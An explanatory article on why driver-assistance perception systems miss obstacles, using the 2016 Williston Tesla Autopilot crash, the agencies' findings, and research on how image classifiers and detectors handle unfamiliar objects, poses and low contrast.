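# Why automated driving systems miss obstacles such as a crossing white truck, and how such misses are reduced

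## The Williston crash and the three explanations of it

An automated driving system misses an obstacle when it fails to report a real object in the car's way, or reports it but does nothing. Engineers call this a false negative. The opposite error, a false positive or false alarm, is reporting an obstacle that does not exist or is not in the way. Braking for a false alarm is called phantom braking. Designers cannot eliminate misses just by making the system brake on weaker evidence, because the car would then also brake more often for nothing.

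Much of the public argument about missed obstacles goes back to a collision near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driving software, drove under a white trailer that was crossing the highway, killing the man in the driver's seat. Nobody has established that the car mistook the truck for an overhead road sign, as people often say, though something like that may have happened in one part of the system. That explanation also omits most of what investigators found.

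A camera records an image, and software must then find and classify the objects in it. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and closing speed from the echoes, but gives little detail about the object that reflected them. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional map of points. The Tesla had a forward camera, a forward radar and a ring of ultrasonic sensors. It had no lidar, which was then far too expensive for ordinary production cars, as Morris explained in *Tesla is Rethinking Its Radar System to Better Prevent Crashes* (2016). Further software determines whether the sensor data indicate an obstacle and whether to act on them. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. Autopilot as a whole was a Level 2 system on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards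 body, meaning that it steered and controlled the speed while the driver had to keep watching the road.

### The crash on US-27A

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

At 4:36 on a Saturday afternoon, a 2015 Model S was heading east on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway with side roads and driveways opening onto it. An oncoming truck with a refrigerated trailer turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a local road. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit, and went underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof. The car continued for about 910 feet, went through a culvert and two wire fences, and broke a utility pole before it stopped. The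 truck driver was unhurt.

The drivers had a clear view along the road. It crests west of the intersection and then runs straight and slightly downhill, and the NTSB calculated a sight distance of 1,132 feet from its profile. A car travelling at 74 mph covers that distance in 10.4 seconds, which is the most time the two drivers could have had to see and respond to each other. The trailer blocked the lane for less time than that. A witness driving behind the truck recalled that the Tesla had already come over the crest when the truck began its turn. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, made its own reconstruction. It reported in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed its investigation, that the Tesla's driver should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds, or about 760 feet of travel at 74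 mph.

Tesla gave the NTSB 53 variables from the car's memory card. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. After that he neither steered nor braked. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, so it was evidently working under ordinary conditions, but it detected none in the final 1 minute 35 seconds. The collision warning and AEB were both on, as far as the data show, but neither activated. The NTSB found no record that the software had identified the truck "either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object".

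A picture from the forward camera would settle a good deal. Investigators did recover images from the memory card, but these came from an earlier and unrelated event. The car also had no standard event data recorder, and no commercial tool could read the data it did store, so the NTSB depended on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret them. (Investigators of a similar underride crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019 were luckier: in that case, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), Tesla supplied forward-facing video of the approach.)

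### What Tesla, Musk and the two agencies said

Tesla gave the first explanation in a blog post of 30 June 2016. The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer "against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in Berg, *White Trailer Proved Invisible to Tesla's Autonomous System*, 2016). A longer extract in Charged EVs' *Tesla driver killed in crash with Autopilot engaged* adds that the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road let the car pass beneath it, so that the windshield hit the bottom of the trailer. By this account, the software failed because the camera image had too little contrast to separate the white panel from the bright sky behind it.

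Radar does not rely on visual contrast, so its failure to trigger the brakes needed a separate explanation. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking. EE Times' *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (2016) reports his post and a statement of 1 July in which Tesla said that the trailer's high white side, together with a radar signature resembling that of an overhead sign, had prevented braking. The Drive's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Is Working on an Autopilot Radar Fix* reports that Musk's post was later removed.

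Such a filter was meant to prevent false positives, which were a real concern. Fortune (2016) illustrated them later that year with a car that treats an overhead highway sign as an obstacle. In a September 2016 post that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk upgrades radar steering for Tesla*, Tesla gave the example of a discarded soda can, whose concave bottom reflects radar so strongly that the can may appear to be a large, dangerous object.

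NHTSA and the NTSB gave a different kind of explanation, based on what the system was designed to do. NHTSA opened investigation PE16-007, covering 43,781 cars, on 28 June 2016. When it closed the case on 19 January 2017, it described AEB across the industry, up to the 2016 model year, as a technology for rear-end collisions. It said the systems should not have been expected to handle crossing-path collisions, in which another vehicle moves across the car's lane. The NTSB agreed eight months later, concluding that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path".

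Mobileye, which made the Tesla's vision chip, had taken this position from the start. In a statement published by Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, Mobileye spokesman Dan Galves said that current AEB was by definition rear-end collision avoidance and that the crash involved "a laterally crossing vehicle". He added that from 2018 Mobileye's products would detect vehicles turning across the car's path, and that from 2020 Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, would include this capability.

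Tesla disagreed in a statement on 1 July, reported by EE Times, saying that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for any interruption of the "ground plane" in the car's path (roughly, anything that breaks up the flat road ahead) if the radar signature was consistent with it. Within two days of the first announcement, the carmaker and its supplier were publicly describing the same braking function differently. Mobileye held that the function did not cover targets like the trailer, while Tesla's account implied that it did but that the sensor evidence had been wrong.

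At the end of July, the Associated Press' *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016) reported another explanation, relying on one unnamed person familiar with a private briefing. Tesla reportedly told Senate Commerce Committee staff that its engineers had two main theories. In the first, the cameras and the radar both failed to detect the truck. In the second, the cameras failed to detect it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false, possibly as the echo of an overpass or a sign.

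### How well the explanations hold up

The bright-sky explanation is plausible because the weather was clear and the trailer was white, so contrast could have been low. Brad Templeton's *Man dies while driven by Tesla Autopilot* (2016), a post on his blog 4brad from the days after the announcement, added that the Mobileye camera recorded only red and grey intensity, which would give the software less colour to work with. The NTSB's findings contradict an analyst's suggestion to EE Times that direct sunlight might have dazzled the camera. The sun was high and behind the car, and the NTSB's witness said that glare was not a problem. The explanation therefore depends on low contrast between a pale trailer in full sun and a pale sky, but without an image from the approach, nobody outside Tesla can check how pale either one looked to the camera.

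Tesla also blamed the bright background for both the driver's and the software's failure to detect the trailer. But the NTSB found that the driver was not paying attention to the road, for reasons it could not determine. There is no evidence that he looked at the trailer and failed to make it out.

The sign explanation requires more assumptions, namely that the radar received an echo from the trailer and that the software discarded it because it resembled the echo of a sign. Musk gave this explanation within days of the announcement. But if the Associated Press's information was correct, Tesla's engineers were still considering four weeks later whether the radar had failed to detect the truck at all, in which case there was no echo to discard.

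Outside experts disagreed as well. Mike Demler, an analyst at The Linley Group, told EE Times that overhead signs hang at least 17 feet above the pavement, while this trailer was low enough to hit a car 56.5 inches tall, so its radar return should have had the wrong height and distance for a sign. He suspected that the radar was aimed too low and picked up only the gap beneath the trailer. Phil Magney of Vision Systems Intelligence thought that the radar had registered the truck but the camera's software could not classify it. Neither man had the car's data. Demler's objection also assumes a radar that measures height well, and Templeton's post on 4brad gives reason to doubt that such radars did. According to the post, most radars of the time disregarded stationary returns because they could not tell a stalled vehicle from a sign or a bridge, and a truck crossing at right angles has the same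 speed signature as a stopped object.

Tesla's next moves are consistent with the sign explanation but don't prove it. In July 2016 Musk wrote that the company was working on using the radar by itself, "decoupled from camera", as Morris reported. In September, according to Fortune, he told reporters that the revised system would brake for "anything metallic or dense". Tesla may have made these changes because it believed its software had discarded a usable radar echo, or simply because it wanted more from a sensor it already had.

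Musk's claim, even if correct, was about radar. A radar echo carries no lettering or colour, and "looks like an overhead sign" describes a class of returns that the software filters out. No published evidence indicates that the vision system labelled the trailer a sign. The popular summary seems to have come from combining the two company statements, with the white trailer taken from the blog post and the sign from Musk's tweet. One week after the announcement, EE Times was already asking who at Tesla could have imagined that its sensors would have trouble telling a white trailer from a road sign.

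### The crossing-path tests

The agencies' explanation has the best evidence, partly because it does not depend on the missing image. NHTSA could test it on a track.

Soon after the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a comparable car, a 2015 Mercedes C300, against a target vehicle ahead in the lane that was standing still, moving or slowing down. It repeated these trials with a human driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with cruise control and lane centring on together. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these rear-end trials, but neither responded effectively when a realistic artificial vehicle crossed its path, either straight across or in a left turn.

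The Mercedes result makes it hard to blame the Williston crash on a peculiarity in Tesla's code. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers whether their AEB was designed to brake for crossing vehicles, and none said it was. Two cars in the tests failed to respond properly to a crossing target other than the white trailer at Williston, so a bright sky is not needed to explain a miss, although it may have made one more likely.

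The regulator already knew about these problems. A project that NHTSA sponsored between 2007 and 2011 tried to develop tests for automatic braking in several kinds of collision, but gave up on validating the tests for crossing-path collisions. The system usually recognized the target "very late or not at all", because the target spent so little time in the sensors' field of view. The project's engineers also couldn't make the brakes respond to crossing vehicles without risking more false activations. That concern applies fully to Williston. The shortage of time explains Williston less well, because a driver could have seen the trailer plainly for at least seven seconds, although it may have been within a sensor's useful range for less time.

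In a footnote, NHTSA linked the design limit to both sensors. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The vision chip classified targets using a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, and the side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target in that set. A trailer seen from the side apparently fell outside the chip's training distribution, which is the range and frequency of examples from which a model has learned.

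The agencies' explanation is still incomplete. Both recorded that the Tesla could brake for more than the rear ends of other cars. According to the NTSB, when the cruise control was on, AEB could also respond to an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. NHTSA likewise noted that in this mode the design covered pedestrians and stationary objects. A trailer across both lanes appears to be a large unclassified object in the path. So "not designed for crossing traffic" explains why the system did not recognize a truck, but not why it also failed to brake for an unrecognized object. One of the sensors, or the software behind it, must have failed to deliver a detection. Tesla has said that the camera may not have separated the trailer from the sky and that the software may have discarded the radar echo. The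 three explanations are compatible, but only the one about the design is supported by independent evidence.

Templeton thought lidar would have helped. He expected it to detect a big white target easily, perhaps from 200 metres, whatever the sky looked like. He considered the more usual range of about 100 metres slightly too short for a full stop from highway speed, but thought the car could still have braked enough to make the impact far milder. He disclosed that he was an adviser to a lidar company, and he was writing before any of the official findings, but neither fact affects the physical point that lidar does not need contrast between the truck and the sky.

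### What the NTSB named as the cause

None of the three explanations appears in the NTSB's statement of probable cause. The agency attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on the automation. It listed Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because the design permitted the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. The NTSB's analysis discussed the car's failure to warn or brake under the heading "Factors Not Affecting the Crash". This is consistent with Level 2 automation, in which the human is responsible for watching the road. The software was not guaranteed to detect crossing trucks, so on this view its failure to detect one was a known limitation that the driver should have been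 covering.

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car sensed force from the driver's hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. Each time, he did enough to stop the warnings, once for nearly six minutes. The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this, and US-27A has crossing traffic.

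The two agencies disagreed about how far the design was to blame. NHTSA found no defect, though it added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed. It judged that Tesla had considered inattentive drivers during development and had dealt with the unreasonable risk, and it called a distraction of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable. The NTSB concluded that force on the steering wheel was a poor way to tell whether a driver was watching the road, since someone can touch the wheel without looking up. Christopher Hart, a board member, went further in a concurring statement that the chairman joined. He wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that one who did might reasonably take US-27A for a highway. He thought the crash showed what can happen when companies introduce automation "because we can", without enough thought for the people who will use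 it.

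## How an image classifier turns a trailer into sky, a sign or background

According to NHTSA's footnote, the side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target for the Tesla's vision chip. Most vision software uses a fixed list of categories, so it either assigns such an object to one of them or reports nothing. Neither agency published any scores from the chip, so the rest of this section describes how such camera software generally works, not what the chip computed at Williston.

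### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, usually in three colours. An image classifier feeds these numbers through a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in these steps, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. The early steps compute local features, such as a change from dark to light across a few pixels. Later steps combine these into larger patterns, such as a wheel or a rear window. The last step computes a raw score, or logit, for each category as a weighted sum of the final features.

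A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into shares by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of category *k* and $p_k$ is its share. Suppose a classifier has only the categories vehicle, sign and background, and a picture of a trailer produces the logits 1, 3 and 4. The exponentials are 2.7, 20.1 and 54.6, which add up to 77.4. Vehicle gets about 3.5%, sign 26% and background 70.5%. The classifier chooses the category with the largest share, so it labels the trailer as background.

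| Logits (vehicle, sign, background) | Vehicle | Sign | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 3.5% | 26% | 70.5% |
| −6, −4, −3 | 3.5% | 26% | 70.5% |
| 3, 9, 12 | 0.01% | 4.7% | 95.2% |

The shares sum to one whatever the picture contains. Engineers call this kind of model a closed-set classifier because it must assign every input to a category on its list. In the second row of the table, all three logits are low, as they might be if the network had found little evidence for any category. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the shares are the same as in the first row. An unfamiliar object therefore still gets a familiar label, and its percentage doesn't show that the evidence was weak.

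Adding an "other" category is of limited help because the network also learns it from examples, so the category covers only things that resemble those examples.

Some driving software classifies each pixel separately, with road and sky among the categories, so it can label a white panel as sky. A classifier can in principle label a trailer as sky, a sign or background, depending on its list of categories and the score it calculates for each.

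### Confidence in unfamiliar images

The top share is not guaranteed to drop when an image is unlike the training data, so the car cannot rely on a low share as a warning. Many image networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, which are operations that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input to such a network, multiplying all the input's values by a large enough factor brings the top share as close to 100% as one likes.

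The proof uses the fact that these networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. The line cannot re-enter a convex region that it has left, and the number of regions is finite, so it eventually stays in one region. There, the logit of category *k* is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ depends on the direction of the line. The category with the largest slope gains a lead that grows linearly with α, and softmax exponentiates that lead. The last row of the table shows a small example, in which tripling the logits of the first row raises the probability of background from 70.5% to 95.2%.

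The theorem requires that no two categories have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. The proof also doesn't cover transformer-based networks, which many newer detectors use, because these networks contain other kinds of operations.

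So the experiments matter more here than the theorem. Hein and colleagues trained networks on four standard sets of small images and scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident about it. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range of brightness, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still produced confidence above 95%. The effect was weaker with ordinary photographs. A network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on test images of the same kind. On pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories, the average was 80%, where an even spread over ten categories would have given 10%. That drop is too small for low confidence to be a dependable warning that an image is unfamiliar.

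In the same paper, the researchers tried to fix this by adding noise images to the training and rewarding the network for spreading its shares evenly across the classes when given one. Confidence on noise dropped to about 11%, even when the researchers altered the noise to provoke a high score, and confidence on house numbers dropped to 26%. But on CIFAR-100, another set of everyday photographs, it stayed at 76%. A trailer under a bright sky has much more in common with everyday photographs than with noise, so this result is discouraging for driving.

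*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis (Corbière, 2022), cites the 2016 Tesla crash in Williston as one of its motivations and describes modern networks as over-confident when they should abstain. That description fits the experiments on small images. Whether it fits the Williston crash is unknown, because a system can also miss a truck while giving every category a low score.

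### What a detector adds, and how it loses a trailer

A classifier labels a whole picture, but a car also needs to know where things are. An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels each box. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) describes the steps in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector design. One network computes features for the whole image. A second network then proposes candidate regions, starting from reference boxes tiled across the picture. It gives each candidate an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. Only the highest-scoring candidates go on to the last stage, which adjusts the edges of each box and chooses a category. One of the categories is background, which the detector assigns to anything it won't report.

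One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, skip the separate proposal step and score boxes across the image in a single pass. Many detectors also replace softmax with an independent score between 0 and 1 for each category. These scores need not sum to one, so an unfamiliar object can score low on all of them. The detector then omits the object from its output instead of mislabeling it.

Finally, the detector deletes every box that scores below a confidence cut-off. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) set any score under 0.20 to zero. That rule would reduce the 3.5% for "vehicle" in the worked example to zero. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which compares two detectors on street scenes, describes a crowded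 scene in which YOLOv5 left out background pedestrians and vehicles at a cut-off of 80% but reported them at 50%, so the higher cut-off had discarded usable evidence that the network had computed.

A wrong label can cause the system to miss a trailer. *FOMO-3D* (2026), which presents a detector built on large pretrained vision models, shows a highway scene in which the detector labels a truck as a trailer. That error is fairly harmless because the detector still outputs a box with a position. Later software could brake for the object regardless of its label, or correct the label as the car gets closer. A wrong label becomes dangerous when it names something the car is allowed to ignore, such as a sign above the road.

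The detector may also report nothing. The trailer's region may get a low objectness score, be classified as background, or fall below the cut-off. The output is then the same as for an empty road. In another scene in *FOMO-3D*, all three detectors compared missed two traffic cones. Later stages normally receive the list of boxes, not the image, so they can't relabel or re-examine an object the detector left out. The system can then find the object only if the camera picks it up in a later frame or another sensor detects it.

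### How training teaches a detector to suppress objects

Detectors learn what background looks like from the parts of the training images that nobody labelled. During training, the software measures how much each candidate box overlaps with the boxes that human annotators drew, dividing the area the two boxes share by their combined area. *SparseDet* (2022) describes the standard rule, which counts a candidate as foreground if it overlaps enough with a labelled object and as background if it barely overlaps any of them. The rule therefore treats a real object that the annotators left out the same way as a stretch of empty road.

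For a region that counts as background, the usual training penalty is $-\ln(1-s)$, where *s* is the objectness score. If the detector gives an unlabelled truck a score of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, compared with 0.1 for a score of 0.1. Training changes the weights to reduce the penalty, which lowers the scores of that truck and of things that look like it. According to *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022), one-stage detectors have the same problem because their classification layer trains on every pixel, including those of unlabelled objects.

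Yang and colleagues randomly removed 10% of the labels from a standard set of photographs and trained Faster R-CNN with the remaining labels. They checked whether it detected each object just before and just after it trained on the image containing that object. After training on an image, the detector was more likely to find the labelled objects in it and less likely to find the unlabelled ones. In one image where only a sofa was labelled, the detector repeatedly found two monitors and a chair as well, but each time it stopped detecting them after training on that image.

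The scores of the unlabelled objects in this experiment recovered between rounds, and the detector found a larger share of them overall as it made its first five passes through the data. The scores recovered because the objects belonged to categories with plenty of labelled examples elsewhere. If annotators never label a category, only a resemblance to labelled things can raise the scores of its objects in this way.

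It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. *Large-Scale Object Discovery and Detector Adaptation from Unlabeled Video* (2017) tested it on KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car. Treating unrecognized objects as background during training had "a very limited effect", but the test measured how well the detector found familiar categories, not what happened to unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues also tried a training penalty that treats unlabelled regions as undecided. It raised the standard accuracy score by only 0.2 and 0.3 points on two carefully labelled sets of photographs, but by 3 points on OpenImages, a larger set with many missing labels. The harm seems to depend on how many objects go unlabelled, and every object in a category outside the list is unlabelled.

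Mobileye's chip may have learned to treat the sides of trailers as background. NHTSA's description of the image set is consistent with this, but nobody has published whether the training images showed trailers from the side.

### What a white trailer looks like to a camera

A white trailer under a bright sky gives an image network little contrast to work with, even if the network has suitable categories. The first steps of the network respond mainly to differences between neighbouring pixels. If the sky measures 240 and the trailer 230 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the difference along the top of the trailer is 10. A dark truck with a brightness of 60 would give a difference of 180. If the exposure is so long that both the sky and the trailer reach 255, the difference is zero, and no later processing can restore it.

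The rear of a car has lights, a number plate, a window and a shadow underneath, all within a small area. The side of a plain trailer is a large rectangle of nearly uniform brightness, much like a patch of sky. The trailer differs from the sky mainly in its outline and in the wheels and tractor at its ends.

A high trailer is also hard to recognize because the camera records the road continuing beneath it, much as it would if the lane were free. In the Williston crash, the Tesla's windshield struck the bottom of the trailer, so the trailer's lower edge must have been close to the height of a camera mounted behind the windshield. Anything at camera height appears near the horizon in the image, at any distance. Most road scenes already have a boundary there, with road or land below and sky above, so an edge in that position is weak evidence of an obstacle.

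Many methods for estimating distance from a single camera also depend on the point where an object touches the ground. For a level camera at height *Y* above a flat road, with focal length *f* in pixels, a contact point *y* pixels below the centre of the image is at a distance of

$$Z = \frac{fY}{y}$$

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sits 1.2 metres above the road, an object whose contact point with the road appears 24 pixels below the image centre is 50 metres away. The lower edge of a trailer at the same distance, 0.9 metres above the road, appears only 6 pixels below the centre. Software that mistakes this edge for the contact point will place the trailer 200 metres away. If the edge is level with the camera, the formula gives no finite distance. The trailer's wheels do touch the road, but only at one end of the long gap beneath it.

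van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, found that a neural network had learned to rely on this cue without anyone programming it to. They studied MonoDepth, which estimates the distance of every pixel in a single image, by pasting cars into street scenes from KITTI. Moving a car up or down in the picture changed the estimated distance. Changing only its size made no difference, although a person would take a smaller car to be farther away.

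Because MonoDepth relies on the contact point, it does not need an object's real size, and it could estimate the distance of some objects that it had never trained on. But van Dijk and de Croon found that it needed a strong edge where the object met the ground. When they pasted in a refrigerator and a dog, which were not in the training set, the network did not detect them reliably. In their example, both objects appear as flat road. MonoDepth is a research network, and there is no indication that the Tesla used anything like it, but the experiment shows that a camera system can miss an obstacle without misclassifying it.

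### How current detectors perform

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2016, but Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, still found high miss rates for trucks. They trained five detectors on about 12,400 street images, all taken in clear daylight, and tested them both on similar images and on a second collection with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Recall is the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, so whatever is missing from 100% is the miss rate. Mahin and colleagues report these recalls for trucks:

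| Detector | Clear day (2,205 trucks) | Fog (401 trucks) | Night (22 trucks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 50% | 42% | 23% |
| YOLOv8m | 58% | 48% | 23% |
| YOLO11m | 59% | 49% | 23% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 67% | 41% |
| DETR | 49% | 42% | 36% |

Even on clear days, the detectors missed 40 to 50 percent of trucks. These counts do not separate near trucks from distant ones, which are harder to detect and less urgent. They also come from single images and from research models with modest training sets, so they do not measure how often a production car would miss a truck in front of it.

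Fog is the closest condition here to a pale trailer against a pale sky, because it reduces contrast. Four of the five detectors found a smaller share of the trucks in fog than on clear days, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while Faster R-CNN found a larger share. The paper concludes that fog did little harm, but it bases this on average precision, a score that combines misses with false alarms. The three YOLO models made fewer false reports of trucks in fog, which offset their extra misses in that score. The foggy and clear images came from different collections, so some of the gap may be due to the trucks rather than the weather. Results were much worse at night, but the sample had only 22 trucks, so a detection rate of 23% means five trucks found.

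Vassilev and colleagues at NIST worked mostly in simulation, so they could change one condition at a time, though they tested detection of a stop sign rather than a vehicle. A simulated car approached the sign at 30 mph, with a stopping distance of about 25.5 metres. When the sign was in full view in clear weather, the average confidence of five current detectors passed 75% well before the car came that close. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, average confidence was practically zero at the stopping distance and did not reach 75% until the car was within about 13.5 metres. The researchers counted every score under 0.20 as zero, so the detectors may have weakly detected the sign earlier. In another run, in bright, clear weather, nothing hid the sign, but the researchers had altered its contrast, texture and colour. Average confidence at the stopping distance was then about 40%.

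Results are far better for vehicles that pass close to the camera. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports that software using a bicycle-mounted camera registered 308 of 315 overtaking vehicles with no false alarms. Four of the seven missed vehicles were hidden behind another one in a nearer lane. The other three were in plain view, but the detector, a recent model called RT-DETR, either failed to find the vehicle as it approached or found it only intermittently after it had passed.

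## How the training data decide which objects are missed

Mobileye's EyeQ3, the vision chip in the Williston Tesla, was trained on rear views of vehicles, and NHTSA noted that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. Rear views suited a function meant to prevent rear-end collisions, because the camera sees the back of the vehicle ahead before such a collision. But a chip trained this way could recognize trucks reliably on a motorway and still fail to recognize the same trucks seen from the side at a junction.

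### New objects, new views and new surroundings

An object can differ from the training data because its category is missing from them, as mattresses might be. A familiar kind of object can also appear from an unfamiliar side, as the trailer at Williston did. In other cases the object and the view are familiar but the light or the surroundings are not, as when a network trained mostly on images of white trailers against trees has to detect one against a bright sky. At Williston, both the view and the surroundings may have been unfamiliar.

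If an object's category is missing from the training data, the network has no correct label to give, and the most useful output would be "unknown obstacle". A truck in an odd position does have a correct label, and Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Strike (with) a Pose* that a network should find it rather than just decline to answer.

More training images can't fix every bad view. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), which examines nine large pretrained vision models, distinguishes uncommon views from accidental ones. An accidental view hides the object's structure, such as a view of a painting from an angle that conceals the picture. Training on more paintings doesn't restore what the camera didn't record. The side view of a plain trailer falls between the two types, because only the trailer's ends identify it.

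### When rarity outweighs the evidence

A classifier learns how common each category is as well as what it looks like. Suppose that overhead structures, such as signs and bridges, outnumber crossing trailers 1,000 to 1 in the training images. The camera then records something that is 50 times as likely to come from a trailer as from a structure. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{structure}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{trailer}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{1000}{1}\times\frac{1}{50}=20$$

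The odds are still 20 to 1 for the structure, or about 95%. These figures are invented, since nobody has published the real ones for any production system. But a well-trained classifier would behave roughly this way, labelling the object a structure even though the image itself is quite strong evidence for a trailer.

That answer is reasonable if the ratio of structures to crossing trailers is the same on the road as in the training data. Of every 21 images with this strength of evidence, 20 would then show a structure, so always answering "structure" would produce the fewest errors. But the ratio depends on the road. A motorway has plenty of bridges and no crossing traffic, while US-27A had side roads and driveways. If structures outnumbered crossing trailers only 40 to 1 on such a road, the same image would be more likely to show a trailer, by 50 to 40. A network trained mostly on motorways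 has learned the wrong ratio for that road.

An error count also gives every mistake the same weight. But mistaking a trailer for a bridge can kill someone, while the reverse mistake causes needless braking. If the odds are 20 to 1 that the object is a bridge, braking still has the lower expected harm when a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The braking software can make that comparison only if the classifier passes on the 5% probability of "trailer" along with its top answer.

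The example also overstates how well the network would do, because it assumes that the network extracts all the evidence in the image. When trailers are rare in the training data, the network treats them as improbable and also has few examples from which to learn what they look like. If it had learned so little that the image favoured the trailer only 5 to 1, the odds would be 200 to 1 for the structure. Correcting only the 1,000-to-1 ratio would not improve the evidence that the network extracts.

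### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn and colleagues measured how unfamiliar views affect Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used detailed computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. When the objects stood upright, at ordinary distances and turned in steps of 30 degrees, the classifier labelled 83% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy for the median object fell to 3.09% when the team turned the objects at random in every direction and moved them around the camera's field of view.

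Tilting an object forwards or backwards by about 8 degrees from a pose that the network had classified correctly was also typically enough to produce an error. Switching between bright, medium and dark lighting changed accuracy by only 2.29 percentage points for the median object, but this is weak evidence that lighting is harmless, because accuracy was already near 3% and could not fall much further. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence.

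The paper mentions the Williston crash as a possible case of an unfamiliar view, but its test of upright objects included vehicles seen from the side, and the network did well on that test. Photographers often take pictures of trucks from the side, so that view is common in ImageNet and unusual only for a chip trained on rear ends. The 3% figure covers mostly tumbling, overturned, very close or very distant objects, which a car meets much less often than crossing trucks.

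Later networks are better at this, though not uniformly. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues report in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) that EfficientNet, one of the strongest image classifiers, failed on 14.5% of random rotations. That test isn't directly comparable with the 2018 one, but the difference is large. For their own study, they showed 51 everyday kinds of object, each upright and rotated, and asked for a choice between two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

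| | Rotated objects labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Humans, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| SWAG, the best of five image networks | 70.1% |

Four of the five image networks made no errors on the upright objects, so rotation alone caused their errors on the rotated ones. The selection was somewhat unfair to the image networks, because EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures. On the other half, SWAG still reached only 82% accuracy. GPT-4 and Claude models also lost accuracy, so handling both images and text was not enough for a large model to match Gemini. Developers have since replaced all of these language models.

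*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (late 2025) found a similar pattern in vision models that developers build on. It gave the models reference views of household objects and scored them on other views. Scores fell as the new view moved further from the references, but much less for some models than for others.

### The overturned truck in Taiwan

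In 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of an overturned truck on Taiwan's National Highway 1, in daylight and clear weather. A truck on its side appears on camera as a flat rectangle instead of the usual rear end with lights and wheels, so the crash looks like a real-world version of the pose experiments.

However, the evidence about this crash is limited. Slashdot's *Tesla Model 3 Drives Straight Into Overturned Truck* (2020) relays a report by the car site Jalopnik, which relied on a video and machine-translated Taiwanese news. According to the translated police account, the driver claimed he had switched on the assistance system and expected it to slow down for obstacles. He braked too late, but nobody was seriously hurt.

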